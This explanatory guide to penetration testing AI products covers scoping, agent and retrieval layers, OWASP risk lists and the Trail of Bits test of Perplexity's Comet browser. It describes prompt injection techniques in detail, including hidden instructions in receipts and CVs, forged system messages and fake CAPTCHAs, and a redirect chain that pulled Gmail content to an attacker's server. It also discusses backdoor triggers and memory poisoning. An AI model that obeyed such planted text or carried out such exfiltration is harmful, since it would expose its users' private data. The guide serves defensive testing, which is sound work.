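# Hiring specialists to penetration-test AI products: what the test covers and what it can establish

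## What is a penetration test of an AI product?

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt by skilled people to break into a defined system and show the consequences. Companies have long bought these tests for their websites and office networks, and they now also buy them for products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived broken and uploads the receipt. The shop's software combines several pieces of text and passes them to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the developers' instructions, which might tell the model to be polite and to refund nothing above fifty pounds. Next come passages that the software has fetched from the returns policy and the order records, a step that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The receipt and the customer's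 message follow. The model can then write a reply or call tools, such as a function that looks up orders and another that sends refunds. Engineers call a model that takes actions through tools, over several steps, an agent. Guardrails, which are filters or classifiers, screen the model's input and output. The rest of the product is ordinary software, from the login page to the payment service.

Somebody who wants a refund for a kettle they never bought could try any of these parts.

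### The usual features

*CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools and techniques of an adversary. The NCSC treats the test as a source of assurance, meaning justified, evidence-based confidence that a system has a stated property. For the shop, that property might be that no customer can get a refund for somebody else's order.

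The testers need permission first, because the same work without it is a crime in most countries. The shop's own permission may not be enough. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for its digital services, requires explicit consent from any third-party supplier whose software the testers want to examine, and a shop like this one probably rents its model from another company. The parties then write down a scope, which lists the components, accounts, data and attack types open to the testers. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* distinguishes the scope, which sets what the testers attack, from the rules of engagement, which set how they do it. The parties also agree on a number of days for the test, although a real attacker has neither a scope nor a deadline. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) asks customers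 of its approved testing firms to allow a realistic amount of time.

Within those limits, penetration testers attack potential weaknesses to learn how easily they can be exploited, whereas a vulnerability assessment only identifies them. Most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would, according to the glossary entry *penetration testing* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one such combination used by Microsoft's internal AI red team. The testers first learned which internal functions the product had by writing prompts in a language that is scarce in training data, a finding that might have seemed minor on its own. They then planted text that led the model to write a script calling those functions,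 and ran the script to extract private user data.

The testers report each weakness they demonstrate as a finding with a severity rating. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* says the report should explain how severe the weaknesses are and how easily somebody could exploit them, and include a summary for non-technical readers.

Sources differ on what a penetration test is for. The NCSC page likens it to a visit to the doctor, who finds high blood pressure in time to treat it. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, from Ministry of Testing, a community of software testers, instead compares it to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the finance team's processes for tracking money every day work. By that comparison, a test that finds many serious faults mainly shows that the company's own checks are failing, and a company that depends on the test to find its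 faults is using it wrongly. In practice, a firm with a new AI product and no checks of its own yet will be using the test to find faults, as in the NCSC's comparison.

### What a language model changes

In older software, careful programmers keep commands and data separate. Without that separation, an attacker can type part of a database command into a form field, and the database will run it. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly thirty years old. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command.

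A language model has no equivalent. NIST (2025) traces many of these products' weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, a flaw it calls similar to the one behind SQL injection. David C, writing for the NCSC in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, considers the comparison dangerous. The model only predicts the next token, a fragment of text. The shop's receipt crosses a trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and nothing in the model enforces that boundary. So the flaw may never have a complete cure. NIST too suggests that designers assume such attacks are possible, so the two sources disagree less than it seems. If a persistent person can usually find some wording that works, getting one injection through is a weak result, and testers' time is better spent finding out what the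 misled model could reach.

A model's output also varies from run to run. A web form that accepts a malicious command will keep accepting it until someone fixes the form, but a model may refuse an attack nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. If each attempt independently has a one-in-twenty chance of working, a tester who tries once will miss the weakness 95% of the time, and one who tries twenty times will still miss it 36% of the time. *AI security testing*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), therefore recommends that testers repeat their runs and report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

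The usual measure is the attack success rate, which needs a label because people calculate it in different ways. Some count the share of attempts that succeed, and others count the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker eventually succeeds. With the numbers above and twenty tries at each task, the same weakness scores 5% by attempts and 64% by tasks. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works, will not stop at the first refusal. OWASP also warns against dismissing a high-impact outcome merely because it was rare in testing.

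Attacks on an AI product do not require code. Much academic work on breaking models uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals, to search for an input that has the desired effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work just as well and sometimes better, and most commercial products do not give outsiders the access that gradient methods typically need. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, some experts compare prompt injection to social engineering, which means tricking people into doing things. The harmful output can also be ordinary text, which a scanner for malicious code would not flag. OWASP gives the example of a car dealership's chatbot that quotes a price, and asks whether the quote would bind the dealer.

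### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text supplied by an attacker that makes a model depart from what its developer or user intended. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. IBM gives the example of a translation app whose user, instead of entering a sentence to translate, tells the model to ignore its directions and return a silly boast. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a document. David C imagines a job candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model in a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve the candidate for interview. NIST points out that an indirect injection often harms the user, in this case the recruiter, who only opened an application.

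These definitions can classify the same attack on the shop's assistant differently. Suppose a customer hides instructions in their own receipt. NIST says an indirect injection comes from a third party, so this one would count as direct. But OWASP lists the contents of a PDF supplied by a user as a typical route for indirect injection. Testers should try this route whichever definition they use.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. For example, a pupil whose homework helper refuses to swear might ask it to play a pirate, hoping the pirate will swear. Older wording in OWASP's *LLM01* used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. NIST treats it as one of several kinds of direct attack, while Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from the Belgian university KU Leuven, calls the jailbreak a goal and prompt injection a method. This last distinction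 helps most in reading a report, because forbidden output and harmful actions can occur separately. An assistant tricked into sending money to a stranger, for instance, may never use a forbidden word.

It is harder to say how much prompt injection matters outside the laboratory. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications ranks it first, for the third year running. Yet OWASP concedes in the list that prompt injection would not make the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if few attackers had tried it so far.

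The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. This risk rose from sixth place to third. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on it. That is a reason for the shop to spend a good part of the test on the refund tool.

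### Red teaming, benchmarks, audits and bounties

AI red teaming is a broad term for adversarial testing of an AI system. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's red team looks for harmful content as well as security holes, and that its members play both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. A penetration test always simulates an attacker. If the shop's assistant insulted a grieving customer unprompted, a red team would report it, but most penetration testers would consider it out of scope.

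In conventional security, "red team" has an older meaning. *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, a copy of a NIST security control, describes a red team exercise as a more comprehensive assessment that reflects real-world conditions, whereas a penetration test may be done mostly in the laboratory. Typing hostile prompts at a chatbot is very different from such an exercise. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites experts who think this kind of prompting is closer to stress testing.

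A benchmark evaluation runs a fixed set of prompts through a model and scores the answers. Anyone can repeat it and compare two models, which is difficult with a penetration test. But the prompts don't adapt to the model's replies, and CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming tools and related resources found that tools of this type may miss behaviour that develops over several turns of conversation. Over half of the evaluation tools used another AI model to judge the answers, and none provided explicit infrastructure for human scoring. The shop also can't learn anything about its own refund function from a model's excellent benchmark score, because the benchmark didn't test that function.

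A compliance audit compares a product, or the company's paperwork about it, with a written requirement. Audits and penetration tests overlap. NIST's guide to security testing (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) lists checking compliance among the uses of the same techniques that find vulnerabilities. But an auditor whose checklist requires a yearly penetration test can mark that item complete after seeing a report, regardless of what the testers found.

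A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. NIST lists bug bounties alongside expert red teaming as a way to evaluate models. Nobody promises to examine any particular part of the product, so a month without reports could mean that the product is sound or that the outsiders lost interest.

Buyers can also spend the same budget on two other sources of assurance, continuous testing and architectural review. Continuous testing means attacking the product repeatedly, mostly with automated tools, on a schedule or whenever the product changes. In an architectural review, a reviewer examines the design, permissions and data flows to see what an attacker could reach if a part failed.

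Sellers do not keep to these definitions. Redfox Cybersecurity's *AI Red Teaming vs AI Pentesting* says job postings and vendor presentations use the two terms interchangeably, though a testing firm has its own reasons for wanting them to be separate services. FlowHunt's *AI Red Teaming vs Traditional Penetration Testing*, also a vendor's page, reserves "penetration test" for documented test cases and assigns creative attacks to red teaming. But NIST's glossary describes penetration testers as mimicking real attackers and combining weaknesses. OWASP's guidance uses the term both ways on a single page, first equating pentesting with conventional security testing and later including prompt injection in the scope of a penetration test for agents.

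Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP wrote its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* partly to help buyers spot these "jailbreak-only" offers. Buyers will learn more from the scope of the test than from the title on the quotation.

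### Why companies buy the test

Organisations usually commission a penetration test because someone needs an answer by a certain date. A product team may need to know whether it can launch. The UK government's *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells public services to bring in a third party before they open a public beta or first handle real user data. A large customer may refuse to sign without a recent report, and some laws and sector rules call for testing. Sometimes the directors want to know what else is vulnerable after an incident. The NCSC buyer's guide urges customers to use the test to improve their security and not to treat it as a "tick-box exercise". This advice is easier to follow before a launch than when a customer only wants to see that a report exists.

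## What does the test cover, and what is usually left out?

A penetration test covers what its scope lists, and testing firms offer quite different scopes. To compare them, a buyer needs a map of the product. The AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI security, maps agents in four layers and retrieval in five. Both maps apply to the shop's support assistant, because it sends refunds and looks up passages from the returns policy.

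### The layers of an agent

The reasoning layer is the model and the text it works from. Testers try to redirect the agent through the chat box and every other source of text, including uploaded files and the output of tools. The layer has failed if, for example, the agent starts arranging a refund that nobody is owed. OWASP advises testing single messages and long conversations separately, because safeguards that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth. Ordinary bugs can also cause failures without any attack. If the code that stores conversations confuses two sessions, the model can receive one customer's chat as part of another's.

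In the tool execution layer, code receives the model's request and runs the function. Testers call functions that the user has no right to call, or change the order number or the amount in a legitimate request. If the refund service pays, the layer has failed. The cause may well be a well-known kind of flaw, such as a missing permission check or SQL injection in the order lookup. MDSec's *Large Language Models* describes the connectors between a model and a company's systems as one of the most important places to attack. They may be new and barely tested, and their developers may have assumed that only insiders would use them, even though a customer who can steer the model can use them too.

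Each tool also comes with a written description that tells the model what the tool does. SRLabs' *AI Security* compares these descriptions with the tools' behaviour, since a tampered tool can return correct results while forwarding the data elsewhere.

The infrastructure layer includes the keys, the logs and the gateway that passes requests between the parts. Testers look for exposed credentials and forgotten administration pages, and check whether a hijacked agent can alter the log of its own actions. SRLabs describes a company's AI assistant that was open to the internet with debug mode switched on. The assistant used Django, a web toolkit whose debug mode shows developers a program's internals when something goes wrong. From there, SRLabs obtained administrator credentials and then identity tokens that the assistant held, without touching the model. SRLabs says this is one case and has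 no figure for how common such faults are, but it tests exposed pages and identities first and the model last.

Some products also split the work between agents. The shop might have one agent that chats and another that approves refunds. Testers then forge a message from the chat agent to the refunds agent, saying that a manager has agreed to a refund. The layer fails if the refunds agent acts without checking who sent the message. Any two programs that exchange messages can lack this check. A product with a single agent has no such layer, and the scope should state this.

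### The layers of retrieval

Documents enter through the ingestion layer. Testers upload malformed and malicious files by every available route to see whether the program that reads PDFs crashes or runs an attacker's code. They also look for server-side request forgery, an old flaw that lets an attacker make a server fetch an address outsiders cannot reach. The shop's software might have this flaw if it follows links inside uploaded documents. The layer also fails if an outsider can add a page to the returns policy.

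In the indexing layer, the software cuts each document into passages called chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Testers try to write to this index and to reconstruct the original text from the embeddings, as someone who stole a backup might. They also delete a document and check that its chunks disappear. If the assistant keeps quoting a generous returns policy after the shop withdraws it, the cause may be an out-of-date cache.

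The retrieval layer picks the document chunks that best match a question. Testers search as different users, and any returned chunk that the user has no right to read counts as a failure. OWASP attributes many such failures to faulty configuration, for instance when the index does not keep the original documents' permissions.

Prompt assembly places the chunks in the model's input. Testers forge a chunk's author, date or source, and the layer fails if the system then gives that chunk more weight than an unlabelled one. Forgery is easier if careless programming lets a document contain the marker the software uses to show where documents end. The model may then treat the text after the marker as the shop's own instructions.

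The output layer is where the model writes its answer and the software displays it or passes it on. Testers plant instructions in documents, ask realistic questions, and check the results for private data or forbidden actions. OWASP wants the planted text to go through the real ingestion process, because testers who paste it straight into the prompt cannot tell whether the system would have retrieved it from the index. It also wants some of the text planted in documents that rank low in the search. Testers also look for an old flaw, cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code. The shop has this flaw if code in a reply runs in the browser of an employee who reviews the chat.

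### Testing access control without the model

Suppose one customer asks the assistant for another customer's order and the assistant declines. The order service may have blocked the request, or it may have sent the record to the model, which then left it out of the reply. The chat window looks the same either way. In the second case, the model is the only protection, and it may decline a hundred such requests before complying with one.

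Testers can bypass the model to check whether one customer can reach another's data. They log in as one customer and request another's record directly from the order service, then query the search index in the same way. This check matters most when one installation serves several organisations, known as tenants, such as when a software company runs assistants for many shops. By OWASP's standard, a retriever that returns another tenant's document has failed even if the model doesn't show it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary.

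The same method exposes limits that exist only in the system prompt, which may be the case for the shop's £50 refund limit. If testers send a £500 refund request directly to the refund service and it pays, nothing outside the model enforces the limit, so an attacker only has to get the model to ignore it.

Direct requests can also mislead if testers send them under the wrong login. An assistant usually acts through a service account, which is a login meant for a program. According to SRLabs, these accounts are often set up in a hurry with more access than the feature needs. Testers need to try both the customer's login and the assistant's, because the order service might correctly reject the first customer's login and still return every order to the assistant's.

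### The risk lists and the firms' scopes

Many firms describe their scope with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August. It has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition, but eight are in a new order, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. "System prompt leakage" is now called "hidden context exposure", which covers any text that the software gives the model but that users are not meant to see.

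The table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The last column compares the list with a 2024 data sheet from Synack, a firm that uses a pool of outside researchers to test products.

| Risk in the 2026 list | Example in the shop's assistant | Did Synack offer to test it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | A receipt hides instructions to approve a refund | Yes |
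| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address | Yes |
| 3. Excessive agency | The assistant can delete orders but only needs to read them | Yes |
| 4. Supply chain | The product uses an outdated or tampered component | Yes |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | A customer plants false claims in feedback used for training | Yes, if the model learns from users |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | One message starts a loop that runs up the model bill | Only copying of the model |
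| 7. Misinformation | The assistant invents a returns deadline | In a separate content audit |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | A customer gets the assistant to recite its system prompt | No matching category |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | A search returns another shop's documents | No matching category |
| 10. Improper output handling | Code in a reply runs in an employee's browser | Yes |

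Synack said it tested eight of the ten risks on an earlier list. Those eight correspond to six of the current ten and part of a seventh. Synack left out model denial of service, which means overloading the model, and overreliance, which means trusting its answers too much. The data sheet gives no reason. Synack may have left out the first because overloading a live product would hurt its customers, and the second because overreliance is a fault in how people use the answers, so testers have nothing to break into.

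The closest current categories have both risen in rank, unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP also counts misinformation among the top risks by recorded incidents. So a risk that this kind of test is poorly suited to may be among the more likely to cause trouble.

Testers can still test these categories to some extent, and Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* includes tests for both. They can test for unbounded consumption without flooding the product. If one crafted message sets off sixty model calls and a normal one sets off three, they can report that an attacker could multiply the bill by twenty. They can also show that the assistant once invented a deadline, but measuring how often it does so requires asking it many ordinary questions, which is a different job from attacking it. Poisoning is even harder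 to test because testers can seldom retrain the model. Cobalt tries feeding the model false information only if the model learns from its interactions.

OWASP released a separate list for agents in December 2025, and it remains the current edition (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten categories: hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust in an agent, and rogue agents. Most of them fit within the four layers. Cascading failures are difficult to reproduce in a small test copy, and a rogue agent may go wrong without any attacker for testers to imitate.

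Few of the published scopes match the current lists. MDSec's page still has the ten categories of the 2023 edition, and Cobalt uses the 2025 numbering. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* adds five risks for agents, including poisoned memory and gradual drift from the agent's purpose, but does not list messages between agents or cascading failures. The firm tells clients to confirm the current framework when they agree the scope, which is good advice because the category numbers have changed meaning. "LLM06" was sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and is now unbounded consumption, so a report that cites the number without a year is ambiguous.

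The depth of the work varies even more than the lists do. Cobalt sells three levels of test. The narrowest covers only prompt injection and ends with an automated report, the next covers an application without retrieval, and the widest adds the retrieval system. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes mostly manual work on the places where a model connects to web applications. Either firm could truthfully tell a buyer that it follows the OWASP list. OWASP asks testers to agree beforehand on which layers they will test, how deeply and with how many attacks, and to report any gap in coverage as a finding.

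### The usual exclusions

A company can only authorise attacks on what it controls. The shop rents its model, so it does not hold the training data or the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Microsoft forbids testers to extract either from its services. A company that trained its own model does hold them. MDSec warns such companies that attackers may try to extract the model's business logic, and SRLabs will test training data and model files if the real risk turns out to be there.

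The model provider's computers are off limits for the same reason, so the shop has to rely on other evidence about them, such as the provider's audits. Under its May 2025 business contract, OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports on request, at most once a year.

A planted backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Testers have almost no chance of guessing the trigger. If it is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 million billion possibilities, and a team that tried a million a day would need about 27 million years to try them all. OWASP leaves permanent changes to a model's behaviour to another kind of testing, which compares the model's outputs with expected ones. A backdoored model would pass that too, unless the test set included the trigger.

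Scopes often exclude deception of staff, because it tests the employees more than the product. Microsoft also forbids phishing through its services. But a blanket exclusion can rule out attacks that belong in the test. For example, if an employee at the shop has to approve large refunds, an attacker might make the assistant send so many requests, or such urgent ones, that the employee stops reading them. OWASP recommends testing this, and the scope can allow it while still excluding fake emails to staff.

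Firms disagree about whether a penetration test should cover harmful content. SRLabs turns down work that is mainly about content safety or bias, and does not consider odd output a vulnerability in itself. Synack sells a separate audit for content and bias. 7ASecurity looks for bias where it is relevant, and TrustedSec includes attempts to make a model disparage its owner's products. One fair argument for keeping the work separate is that deciding whether a reply is offensive takes a different kind of judgement from deciding whether a refund went out. Buyers who want harmful content tested should ask for it explicitly.

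Tests also tend to leave out large-scale misuse. Ten thousand accounts that each claimed £49 would cost the shop £490,000, even though no refund exceeded the limit. Testers with a few accounts can show that one false claim succeeds, but not whether the shop would notice ten thousand. Suppliers restrict the traffic that such a test would need. Microsoft, for instance, prohibits denial-of-service testing and automated testing that generates excessive traffic.

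### Choices that change the result

CSET compares scoping a test to deciding what to give people hired to break into a bank's vault. The bank might give them lockpicks if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried about con artists. Lockpicks could make employees suspicious of a tester who is trying to con them, so a test equipped for one danger may reveal little about the other.

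The same is true of what testers know at the start. In a black-box test they know only what an outsider could learn, in a white-box test they see the design and the source code, and a grey-box test lies in between. SRLabs tests in three stages, first as an ordinary user, then with access to the prompts and to how the tools are connected, and finally with the code. It says that each stage finds problems the others cannot. If there is time for only one, giving testers an insider's view is usually the better choice, because a real attacker can spend months working out what the refund function is called, and there is little point in paying testers to spend a week on it.

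The shop should also give testers at least two customer accounts and one employee account. With only one customer account, they can't check whether customers can read each other's orders.

A test copy lets testers send refunds and delete records without harming anyone. The results apply to the live product only if the copy matches it, which is why OWASP asks for the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration. The assistant that SRLabs examined had debug mode switched on, but a freshly built copy might not have. The shop can reduce this risk by letting the testers compare the copy's settings with the live ones.

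When testers attack a product with its guardrails on, they see what an attacker would see, and OWASP recommends sending attacks through the product's normal filters. Testers can also turn the guardrails off to learn what happens once someone gets past them. A report should present the two sets of results separately because they measure different things.

The scope should also specify the model version. 7ASecurity warns that a model accessed through a third party's interface can behave differently from one release to the next.

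Suppliers' rules can exclude whole layers of a product from the test. Under the policy in Microsoft's *Pen testing*, a shop that runs its assistant on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, can authorise testers itself and no longer has to notify Microsoft. Outside testers need this authorisation in writing. Microsoft encourages attempts to get round a system prompt within the customer's own account, but testers who find a flaw in Microsoft's services must report it and not use it to go further.

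Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also lets customers test their own infrastructure on a list of services without prior approval, according to *Vulnerability Reporting*. The list does not include its hosted contact centre. AWS refuses all customer penetration tests of that service and requires approval at least two weeks ahead for tests with heavy traffic, according to *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*. A shop that built its support assistant there would have to leave the contact centre out of the penetration test.

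Contracts with model providers can also restrict testing. OpenAI forbids business customers from bypassing its safety mitigations and may suspend the service if they break its terms. A tester's jailbreaks could look like a breach, and if the test shares an account with the live product, a suspension would cut off the shop's real customers. An OpenAI policy explains how to request authorisation for testing. The shop would be wise to do so and to give the testers a separate account.

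### A narrow and a wide scope for the shop

Suppose the shop buys three days of testing on the chat window alone. The testers work on a copy with one customer login and the guardrails on. Uploads are out of scope, and a dummy function that always reports success replaces the refund service. The testers may well talk the assistant into a £500 refund, but they cannot say whether the real refund service would have blocked it, so the finding could be serious or a false alarm. They would miss instructions hidden in receipts, a search index that gives one customer another's orders, and an exposed debug page on the live site.

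A wide scope would add two more logins, uploaded receipts, the policy documents, the source code, and direct requests to the order service, the refund service and the search index. The copy would run the real refund code, connected to a fake bank account, and the testers would compare its settings with those of the live product. This test could find everything the narrow one missed. It would still miss a backdoor in the model, a break-in at the model provider, and a ring of ten thousand people each committing small frauds, and it would give little idea of how often the assistant makes up a deadline.

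The wide scope also needs more time. The shop has only one agent, so it has eight of the nine layers. If it pays for eight days of testing, each layer gets about one day. An attack on the chat window that takes three days of conversation to work out might then turn up only in the narrow test.

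## What happens during an engagement?

Companies seldom publish the results of their penetration tests. One exception is the test of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser's AI features before launch. The testers were working in April 2025, and Comet launched on 9 July, according to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser* (2025). Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026) describes the attacks and the firm's advice but does not give the test's length, team size or price.

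The Comet browser has an AI assistant in a sidebar. It can read the current page and the user's browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. If the user is logged in to an email account or a bank, anyone who can steer the assistant may be able to reach those accounts too.

### Planning and mapping

In the planning stage, the client and the testers agree on the scope and the rules. The Japan AI Safety Institute also includes here the choice of an outside firm, the preparation of a test environment and the "escalation flow", which sets out whom the testers should alert if they find something that can't wait for the report. The only public detail about the scope of the Comet test is that it concerned the AI-powered browsing features.

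Trail of Bits then built a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want from a system and how they might get it. The model divided Comet into two main trust zones, areas that deserve different degrees of trust. One was the user's computer, with its browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in to websites). The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked at the assistant's tools for fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the history, because data could move between the zones through each one.

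Hired testers can ask their client for much of this information, but outsiders have to work it out. For *Perplexity Comet*, researchers at the security firm Zenity took the Comet browser apart to learn how the model on Perplexity's servers communicates with it and which tools the model can call. How finely to divide the map is a matter of judgement. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a general threat model for browsers with built-in agents, has four trust zones, while the threat model for Comet had two.

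### Attacking the assistant

A map is useful only once testers turn it into guesses they can check. For Comet, they guessed that a hostile web page could make the assistant collect private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. They chose the user's Gmail messages as the data. Every attack began with the same innocent request from the user, to summarise a page that belonged to the attacker. Having the fixed goal of stealing the emails made the results easy to judge, since testers only had to check whether the emails reached the attacker's server.

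Browsers normally prevent this kind of theft with the same-origin policy, a rule that stops a page on one website from reading another. The rule did not help here because the assistant acts with the user's access. In most of the attacks, the hostile page told the assistant to open another address on the attacker's site, and that address redirected the browser to Gmail. The assistant read the inbox as if it were part of the same page, then sent the text to the attacker.

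Trail of Bits found four types of prompt injection that worked. The simplest presented the attacker's orders as directions for summarising the page. Another imitated a security check, such as a CAPTCHA. The other two used formatting to pass off text on the page as a message from the system or from the user. The testers built five attacks from these types and found many of them particularly effective in combination. In one two-step attack, the first page contained a fake message from the user giving permission to share personal information with the attacker's site, and a second page relied on that permission to ask for the emails.

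Misspellings in one of the Comet attacks suggest that a person wrote it by hand, but software can also generate variations of such attacks. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) applies fuzzing to browser assistants, using a language model to generate hostile pages and a live browser to open them.

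Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Perplexity and two American universities, built a more elaborate tool in *BrowseSafe++*, an automated attacker that plants an injection in a page, runs an agent on it and checks whether the attack reached its goal. If the attack failed, one model analyzes the failure and another rewrites the injection. They tried this on seven models, with 1,024 tasks each and up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections, most of them collected from real websites, succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. After rewriting, the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. A tester who uses only a library of known attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how well the product resists injection.

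Even with the tool, someone still has to decide what an attacker would want. In the Comet test, the idea of using a summary to reach Gmail came from the map, and rewording alone would not have produced it.

The Comet testers proved the impact by getting emails onto an attacker's server. Such proof doesn't need a real victim. For a later attack on Comet, described in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the researchers used one Google account as the attacker and another as the victim, and stole a file of dummy passwords.

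### The recommendations and Perplexity's response

Trail of Bits published five recommendations, which it addressed to any company that builds AI into a product:

- Map the trust boundaries and data flows before launch.
- Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.
- Keep a library of injection techniques, including multi-step ones, and run them against the product regularly.
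- Give the agent only the permissions that its main job needs.
- Validate and monitor the AI's input as one would any other untrusted input.

The second recommendation is the hardest to follow, because the model doesn't enforce such levels. The fourth is more dependable, because an assistant that can't open Gmail while it summarises a page can't leak the emails, even if the page misleads it.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the same account that the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that the threat-modelling framework now informs its testing. The account mentions no retest, so Polley's statement is the only public evidence that the repairs worked.

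The company also researched the problem and released a detection system called BrowseSafe, which caught 91% of attacks according to The Decoder. Polley co-wrote the *BrowseSafe++* paper, which gives reason for caution about relying on a model's ability to recognise attacks. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out tasks on hostile pages and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an injection. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also identified the page as an attack when asked.

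### The stages and OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026, describes a general method for this kind of work. The method has eight phases, which correspond closely to the stages of an ordinary penetration test.

| Stage of a test | Phase in OWASP's manual | The Comet test |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planning | Perplexity ordered a test of the AI features before launch |
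| Mapping the product | Reconnaissance, attack surface mapping | Testers drew two trust zones and the tools that connect them |
| Forming attack hypotheses | Attack surface mapping | A hostile page might use the assistant to read Gmail |
| Manual and tool-assisted attack | Exploitation, persistence | Four types of injection worked; the account describes no test of persistence |
| Proof of impact | Impact assessment | Emails reached an attacker's server |
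| Report | Reporting | Trail of Bits published five general recommendations |
| Repair and retest | Remediation | Perplexity said it had closed the gaps; the account mentions no retest |

The security vendor NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the text was still a draft. During reconnaissance, testers might infer which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses requests. During mapping, they write a test plan by comparing the product with lists of known threats. The lists make them less likely to forget a familiar attack, but won't include attacks peculiar to the product, so part of the plan has to come from thinking about what the product does.

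Persistence is the phase buyers are most likely to overlook. Testers check whether an attack can outlast the chat where it began, for example by corrupting the agent's memory or its tools. If the shop's assistant kept notes on its customers, a false note that one of them was entitled to automatic refunds might still lead it to issue refunds a month later.

In the draft's remediation phase, the testers supply a way to detect each attack that worked, and the developers add the attack to the automated tests that run when the software changes. Both steps take little effort while everyone still remembers the details of the attack.

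Real tests don't follow the phases in strict order. Testers often return to mapping the product after an attack fails. Zenity's researchers planned their attack on Comet in reverse, deciding what data to steal and how to get it out before looking for a way in.

### Writing up a finding

One of the attacks on Comet included a fake system warning that accidentally contained three misspelled words. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who recreated the attack from a description without the typos would have concluded that there was nothing to fix. A finding therefore needs to include the exact input, preferably as an attached file.

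It also needs the system's starting state, including the account, the conversation so far, the stored memory and the available tools. Chen and colleagues returned their test environment to the same checkpoint before every attempt, so that nothing left over from one could affect the next. They also defined success before they began. Testers who define it afterwards can be tempted to report an odd reply as a serious finding.

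The report should count the tries made while developing an attack separately from those made with the finished version. Zenity Labs refined a malicious calendar invitation against its own victim account until it worked reliably. By its account, an attacker could then use the finished invitation on a real target with a single attempt. Combining the two counts would make the attack look far weaker than it was. According to NeuralTrust, the draft manual's measures include the attack success rate and "pass@k", which usually means the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The public account of the Comet test says that some injections "often" worked, which is enough detail for a blog post, but the client needs the counts.

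In one version of Zenity's attack, Comet warned the user, but only after the data had left. Detection worked but came too late, which needs a different fix from a filter that misses the attack. "The model was fooled" is a poor description of the control that failed because it could refer to either problem.

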